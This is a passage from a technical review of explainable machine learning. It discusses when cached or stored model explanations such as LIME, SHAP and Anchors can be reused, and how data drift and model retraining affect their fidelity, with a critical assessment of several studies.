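Instead of testing an explanation each time, a system can work out in advance where it is safe to reuse. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest cube around an input x₀ in which the explanation's fidelity never falls below a threshold θ. For a surrogate g, they want the largest w such that

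$$1-|f(x)-g(x)| \ge \theta \quad\text{whenever every feature of } x \text{ is within } w \text{ of its value in } x_0$$

In the small model, the stored surrogate is 2.5a + b + 0.5c. If a, b and c can take any value and each moves by at most w from 1, the largest possible error is w + w². With θ = 0.75, the error can be at most 0.25, so w is about 0.21. The case with c = 0 is far outside this cube, and its fidelity is 0.5, so the system would compute a new explanation.

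A cube can also be too restrictive. The surrogate and the model give b the same weight, so changing b causes no error, but the cube still limits b to within 0.21 of 1. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest extending the method to allow a different width for each feature.

No formula gives the largest error for a real model, so the method searches for it. It samples up to Q points in a cube and measures the explanation's fidelity at each. If they all reach the threshold, it tries a larger cube and samples only the untested part. If a point fails, it tries a smaller cube that excludes that point. In the experiments, the method tried up to ten cubes per explanation.

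The guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose that p is the share of the tested region where fidelity is within ε of its lowest value. With points drawn uniformly at random,

$$P(\text{lowest sampled fidelity is more than } \varepsilon \text{ too high}) \le e^{-Qp}$$

With 1,000 points and p = 1%, this probability is below 1 in 20,000. With p = 0.01%, the bound is 90%, so the search could easily miss a small pocket where the explanation fails. The true p is unknown, and Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the same samples. They also offer an adaptive version that samples more around the points with the lowest fidelity. This version worked best when there were many features.

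The cubes also get smaller as the number of features grows, because errors from different features can add up. In one artificial test with d features, the correct w was 1/d, or 0.0001 for 10,000 features. Cubes this small would rarely contain a second photograph. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest defining the cubes in a learned space with fewer dimensions.

Researchers tested how much reusing explanations could reduce computation on a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, with 23 features per applicant. They picked an applicant at random, computed and certified a LIME explanation, removed every applicant it covered, and repeated this until none were left. They needed explanations for about a tenth of the applicants and reported 80% fewer runs of the model.

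However, they counted an applicant as covered if the top 60% of the features, as ranked by LIME, were inside the cube, even if the rest were not. When they required 80%, the explanations covered almost no other applicants. Most of the reuse therefore happened outside the certified cubes, where the guarantee doesn't apply. The average fidelity for covered applicants was still above 0.75, so the approach worked reasonably well in this experiment, but the evidence for this is the measured fidelity, not the certificate. They also left out applicants whose own explanation had a fidelity below 0.75.

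The saving also depends on how many model runs a fresh explanation takes. The 80% figure assumes 5,000, LIME's default. Certification can take up to 10,000 more, and at that maximum an explanation has to serve more than three applicants before it saves any runs. The saving would be smaller relative to the 1,000 samples that Dhurandhar and colleagues used for the explanations of credit data in their experiments.

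Even where a stored explanation is faithful enough, an explanation computed for the new input may give different reasons. A certified explanation shared on average 85% of its top five features with the explanations computed for the applicants it covered, and the rank correlation was 0.74. For randomly chosen applicants outside the certified region, the figures were 77% and 0.61. The match was therefore closer inside the region, but much of the similarity was also present outside it.

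A threshold of 0.75 is also lenient for credit decisions, because it allows a surrogate to predict a 30% chance of default when the model predicts 50%. A stricter threshold would make the explanations more accurate, but each one would generally cover fewer applicants.

Explanation methods involve a similar trade-off, so the explanation that covers the most people is not necessarily the best one for any of them. LIME's certified regions were usually much wider than SHAP's, but SHAP typically matched the model exactly at the input being explained, while LIME sometimes didn't. For one applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the applicant's own input, so its explanation had no certified region.

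### Adapting a stored rule to the new input

A cache can also start from a stored explanation and finish it for the new input. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) does this with the if-then rules of Anchors. Anchors builds a rule one condition at a time and spends most of its computing time running the model on perturbed inputs to test possible conditions.

MAnchors stores unfinished rules, which are more general and therefore easier to reuse. If each feature is 0 or 1, the small model with the approval threshold of 2.5 approves a case only when a = 1 and at least one of b and c is 1. For the input a = b = c = 1, "a = 1 and c = 1" is a complete rule because it guarantees approval, but it doesn't apply to a new case with a = b = 1 and c = 0. The unfinished rule "a = 1" does apply, and adding "b = 1" completes it.

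When a new input arrives, MAnchors finds the most similar stored input and adapts its unfinished rule in two steps:

1. Replace each condition with the closest match in the new input. For example, a rule that depends on the word "best" in one review may become a rule about "nice" in another.
2. Add conditions and test them on perturbations of the new input until the rule is precise enough.

If no stored input is similar enough, MAnchors runs the ordinary Anchors algorithm and stores an unfinished rule from it.

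Unlike XaaS, MAnchors measures the quality of every reused explanation on the new input. Its precision is almost the same as that of Anchors, which is expected because both methods keep adding conditions until they meet the same precision target. If starting from a poor match worsens the explanation, the result is more likely to be a longer rule that covers fewer cases than a less precise one.

Yu and colleagues saw this effect when they explained how the language model Llama 3 8B classified film reviews. MAnchors reduced the average time per explanation from 513 to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. Average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and the average rule grew from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions. For five smaller models, MAnchors was 1.7 to 2.1 times faster than Anchors.

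The loss of coverage is small partly because they chose the settings that gave the largest speedup while keeping the average change in coverage below 10% and in rule length below 25%. In tests with another language model, Gemma-2-2B, coverage fell from 0.50 to 0.48 on news articles but from 0.17 to 0.13 on a second set of film reviews, a loss of almost a quarter.

The precision target of 0.95 was also less strict than it sounds, because under the paper's definition a rule only needed a 40% chance of reaching it. A rule could therefore pass without strong evidence that its precision was really 0.95. This doesn't bias the comparison, since it applied to both methods.

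Precision, coverage and length don't show whether the adapted rule gives the same reasons as a fresh one. Suppose the small model had a fourth feature, d, and approved any case with a and at least one of b, c and d. For an input with a, b and d present, the rules "a = 1 and b = 1" and "a = 1 and d = 1" would have the same length and perfect precision. If b and d were equally common, the rules would also have the same coverage. Starting from a stored rule that includes b, MAnchors could then return the first rule where a fresh search would have returned the second, and both would be true of the model.

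## Explanations kept after the data or the model changes

Stored explanations can become outdated. New inputs may drift away from the data the model was built on, or a retrained model may replace the old one while the old explanations remain in use. Companies usually monitor a model's accuracy, but in either case accuracy can stay the same while an explanation stops matching the model.

### When only the inputs drift

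If the model, the input and the baseline all stay the same, an exact explanation from last year is identical to a fresh one. But many baselines are averages over other people, and these averages drift. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where wᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average. Suppose an approval score rises by 1 for every 10,000 of income. An applicant who earns 40,000 gets a contribution of +0.5 when the average income is 35,000, but −0.5 if the average rises to 45,000. The applicant, the model and the score are the same, but income has changed from a reason for approval to a reason against it.

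Drift in the data may not show in the model's outputs. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that adds two features. In the old data the first feature lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The scores have the same distribution as before, but relative to the old averages, the first feature now contributes 1 more on average and the second 1 less. The paper proposes detecting such changes by training a classifier to tell old explanations from new ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, it has found no change.

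Typical explanations can change without losing fidelity, as in this example, where they are exact both before and after. But surrogates can lose fidelity. The postcode surrogate's agreement with the lender's income-based model fell from 95% to 81% once postcode and income were unrelated. If repayment depends only on income, people moving house would cause this loss without affecting the model's accuracy.

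### When a retrained model takes over

A refusal letter explains a decision by the model in use at the time, so it doesn't become false when the lender replaces that model. But applicants act on such letters months later. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of an applicant who is told to raise their credit score by 50 points and reapplies after an update. They measure how much advice survives by the validation rate:

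$$\text{validation rate} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} M'(x)$$

Here X contains the applicants' profiles after they have followed the advice, and M′ is the new model, which outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If M′ approves 80 out of 100 applicants, the rate is 0.8.

Advice with a larger safety margin stays valid through more model updates, but Ganesh and colleagues found that it disadvantages underrepresented groups. They suggest that lenders share the burden by choosing, among equally good new models, one that keeps more of the old advice valid. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) adds that applicants who follow advice change the data used for retraining. The paper requires the new model to accept everyone for whom the advice worked under the old model, regardless of how much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

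Retraining can change the reasons for a model's predictions even when the data and the accuracy stay the same. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in random aspects of training, such as the starting weights. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy within a pool was at most half a percentage point, yet for up to about half of the images, at least two of the similarly accurate networks predicted different classes. An image counts even if only one network differs from the rest, so any two networks would disagree much less often. Networks that predicted the same class could also differ in their top features. On tabular data, these features generally differed most when the starting weights varied.

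Keeping an explanation is riskier still when the new model is of a different type. Among models that gave the same answer, Thackshanaramana found that the rank correlation between Shapley values averaged 0.68 for two tree-based models, but 0.42 for a tree-based model and a logistic regression. In census data, the top three features for boosted trees and a logistic regression differed by at least one feature for 199 of 200 people.

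### Old explanations of a fraud detector

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested old explanations on a retrained model. The study used 590,540 card transactions in chronological order. The first 60% were the original training data, and the rest formed four equal windows.

The detector was an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random until each transaction is separated from the rest. Unusual transactions take fewer splits to separate, so they get higher anomaly scores. ExIFFI, the explanation method, follows a transaction through these splits. If a split on one feature leaves 2 of a group of 100 training transactions on this transaction's side, ExIFFI credits that feature with 100/2 = 50.

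Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had significantly different distributions in the later windows. Most of these changes were probably small, because with so many transactions even a tiny difference is statistically significant. Ozechi found no significant change in the relationship between the features and fraud.

To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced the five top-ranked features with their medians from the original training data and calculated

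$$\text{relative score change} = \frac{|\text{score}(x') - \text{score}(x)|}{|\text{score}(x)+\epsilon|}$$

where x′ is the altered transaction and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A larger change counts as higher fidelity. The table shows how much the retrained model's score changed when the five features came from its own explanation, from the old model's explanation or from a random draw.

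| Window | Fresh explanation | Old explanation | Random features | Old ÷ fresh | Old ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.19% | 0.75 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.19% | 0.72 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.19% | 0.77 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.21% | 0.72 | 13.7 |

The old explanations still picked out influential features, but those features had only about three quarters of the effect of the ones in fresh explanations. The gap did not grow over the four windows.

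This comparison is fairly convincing because it tests both explanations on the same model. It is less clear that drift caused the gap, since the gap was already about as large in the first window as in the last. Isolation Forests are built randomly, so two trained on the same data would also give somewhat different explanations. Retraining on the original data with a new random seed would be a useful control. If the old explanations again had about three quarters of the effect, the cause would be replacing the model, not drift.

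The paper's methods section describes training each new model on a single window, but the text accompanying the results above describes training on cumulative data. These are probably different sets of models, because the effect of fresh explanations in window 2 is 4.1% in these results and 2.9% in the paper's other main table. If the cumulative data included the original training period, the new models shared 60% to 86% of their training data with the old one, and the gap could be larger for a model trained only on recent data.

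The transactions in each window were new, so the old model presumably explained them after they arrived rather than reusing stored explanations. A cache that returned last year's explanation of a similar transaction would add a second error, because the two transactions differ.

### Did fidelity fall within each model?

The other table covers each model's own explanations across the windows. Ozechi concludes from it that drift reduces fidelity even when the model stays fixed.

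| Training data | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original period | 3.49% | 3.37% | 3.27% | 3.17% | −9.1% |
| Window 1 | 3.28% | 3.08% | 3.06% | 2.93% | −10.7% |
| Window 2 | 3.35% | 2.90% | 3.08% | 3.04% | −9.2% |
| Window 3 | 3.14% | 2.86% | 2.95% | 3.03% | −3.5% |
| Window 4 | 3.06% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.89% | −5.6% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. If fidelity fell as the data moved away from the training data, the model trained on window 4 should do best there. Instead it does worst there and best on window 1, like every other model. Something about the transactions in window 1 seems to make scores easier to change. Window 1 had the highest fraud rate, for instance, at 4.3% compared with 3.1–3.7% in later windows.

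A smaller score change can also mean that the model has become less responsive. If a model reacted half as strongly to every feature, an explanation could still identify the right five features, but their measured effect would be half as large. In the original model's explanations, the top five features' share of total importance fell from 18% to 17% over time, so their effect should be somewhat smaller even if the explanations are faithful. A better test would compare the score change with the change that the explanation implies.

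The study also does not show fidelity falling while performance stays steady. The original model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Ozechi says in the discussion that detection and fidelity declined together, but concludes that detection metrics do not reveal a loss of fidelity. That may be true, but the evidence for it comes from other studies.

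Ozechi acknowledges that the results cover one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method. They also rest on a single measure of fidelity, which ignores whether the score moves in the expected direction.

### Why some explanations survive retraining better

Meyer, Ley and colleagues derived a limit on how much a neural network's gradients can change when the network continues training on slightly different data (*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, 2023).

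The first limits how far the network's parameters θ can move. Let d be the average distance between old and new data points after pairing them as closely as possible, and let L be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. Switching to the new data then raises the old network's loss by at most Ld. Training also uses weight decay, a penalty of γ‖θ‖² on large parameters, which makes the loss rise by at least γr² at a distance r from the new minimum. If the old and new minimum losses are about equal, γr² can be at most Ld, so

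$$\|\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}\| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}} + C$$

where C allows for a difference between the two minimum losses. Ignoring C, four times as much weight decay halves the limit, and a shift four times as large doubles it.

The second step limits how much the gradient changes as the parameters move. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, the two steps together give

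$$E\,\|\nabla f_{\text{new}}(x)-\nabla f_{\text{old}}(x)\| \le \bigl(\|\theta\| + \beta P(\theta)\bigr)\left(\sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}} + C\right)$$

Here ‖θ‖ and P(θ) measure the size of the weights, averaged between the old and new networks, and β is the maximum curvature of the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The common ReLU function has a sharp corner, so the limit is infinite. Softplus rounds off the corner, and a smaller β makes the curve smoother.

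This is an upper limit, so explanations may change much less than it allows. It also assumes that the loss is approximately quadratic near its single minimum, which is often untrue of neural networks.

Meyer and colleagues therefore tested the predictions on larger networks, which they retrained from scratch. One experiment used health and economic data to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the median. They trained the first network on data from before 2012 and the second on data from all the years.

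| Activation, weight decay | Average change in gradient | Same top three features, with the same signs | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0 | 0.295 | 19% | 93.3%, 93.7% |
| ReLU, 0.001 | 0.150 | 18% | 93.9%, 93.7% |
| ReLU, 0.01 | 0.003 | 30% | 93.4%, 92.5% |
| Softplus (β = 10), 0.001 | 0.102 | 29% | 92.9%, 93.2% |
| Softplus (β = 5), 0.001 | 0.076 | 39% | 91.5%, 92.6% |

The gradients changed in the direction expected from the theory, but the improvement is smaller than it looks from the second column. Between the first and third rows, the change in gradient fell by a factor of about 100, while the share of cases that kept the same top three features rose only from 19% to 30%. Heavy weight decay can shrink the gradients, and therefore the differences between them, even if the features' ranking changes as often as before.

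Meyer and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to FICO credit data and retrained the model. Test accuracy stayed about the same, but with KernelSHAP, only 19% of applicants kept the same top three features with the same signs. Some of the changes may come from sampling error in KernelSHAP, but gradient explanations, which have no sampling error, did worse, at 7%. SmoothGrad, which averages many gradients, was much more stable, at 90%, but the experiment didn't test whether its explanations were faithful to either model.

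Meyer and colleagues started both networks from the same random weights, so ordinary retraining may change explanations even more. Their results for tree-based models, which the theory doesn't cover, were mixed.

### Comparing attributions before and after an update

An audit can measure directly how much an update changes the attributions. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract the old model's attributions from the new model's for the same input:

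$$\Delta\phi(x) = \phi_{\text{new}}(x) - \phi_{\text{old}}(x)$$

They use leave-one-out values and compare Δφ with the change in the model's score, Δf, in two ways:

$$\text{DCE} = E\,\Bigl|\sum_j \Delta\phi_j(x) - \Delta f(x)\Bigr|, \qquad \text{BAC} = \operatorname{corr}\bigl(\|\Delta\phi(x)\|_1,\; |\Delta f(x)|\bigr)$$

The delta conservation error (DCE) measures how far the sum of the changes in attribution is from the change in score. Behaviour–attribution coupling (BAC) measures whether attributions change most on the inputs where the score changes most. In BAC, ‖Δφ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in attribution.

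Old explanations can still be right when the DCE is high. If 2a + b + c replaces the small model 2a + b + ac, the score with every feature at 1 is still 4, but the leave-one-out values change from (3, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The DCE is therefore 1, and the old explanation overstates the effect of a. If the update instead adds 1 to every score, the DCE is again 1, but the leave-one-out values stay the same, so the old explanation is still exactly right.

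Hemmat and Fatemi compared 45 pairs of models, covering five model families and three small datasets.

| Model family | Average total change in attributions | DCE | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36.2 | 29.6 | 0.81 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.4 | 18.0 | 0.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.3 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

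The large values for the first two families may come from the choice of score. These models have no natural margin, so Hemmat and Fatemi use log-odds. Both families often output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so the formula adds 10⁻⁹ to the numerator and denominator of the ratio to keep the log-odds finite. A change in probability from 0.99 to 1 then raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 20.7.

In five pairs, the DCE was 0 and the ten most important features were the same. These updates changed almost nothing. Three only changed how the nearest-neighbour model searches for neighbours, and in another, both settings made a random forest consider three of the 13 features at each split. The results confirm that the software works, but they provide little evidence about small updates that do change a model.

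High BAC is also hard to interpret. One of the highest values, 0.96, came from a change to a support vector machine setting that Hemmat and Fatemi elsewhere call cosmetic. A correlation ignores the size of the changes, so it can be high even when all of them are negligible.

A low BAC is more useful when the attributions have changed a lot, because it can show that a model produces the same outputs for different reasons. Hemmat and Fatemi treat an update as risky if BAC is below 0.2 and the change in attributions is medium or large. None of their pairs involved retraining on new data, so this threshold is untested for routine updates.

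### When to compute a new explanation

For a fixed model, the example from Mougan and colleagues supports monitoring the explanations as well as the scores. A shift is a reason to check whether the baseline is still appropriate and whether surrogates still fit, but it doesn't make exact explanations of past cases wrong.

Ozechi's results support recomputing explanations after a model update whenever people will read them as the current model's reasons. A fraud investigator could still use the old explanations as a rough guide to which features to check first. The results don't support recomputing on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, because the gap was present from the first window and didn't grow.

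Experiments by Meyer and colleagues suggest that smoother networks and stronger weight decay can reduce the number of explanations that change. But even in their most stable setting on the life-expectancy data, 61% of cases had different top three features or different signs, so neither technique removes the need for new explanations.

An audit like Delta-Audit could save some of the work, although it needs new explanations for a sample of cases. Hemmat and Fatemi use at most 256 cases, which would be under 3% of a store of 10,000. If the sample shows that the two versions are effectively the same model, the lender can keep the rest of its stored explanations. Otherwise, it should replace the explanations it uses for current decisions and keep the old ones, labelled with the model version, as a record of why it made the earlier decisions.
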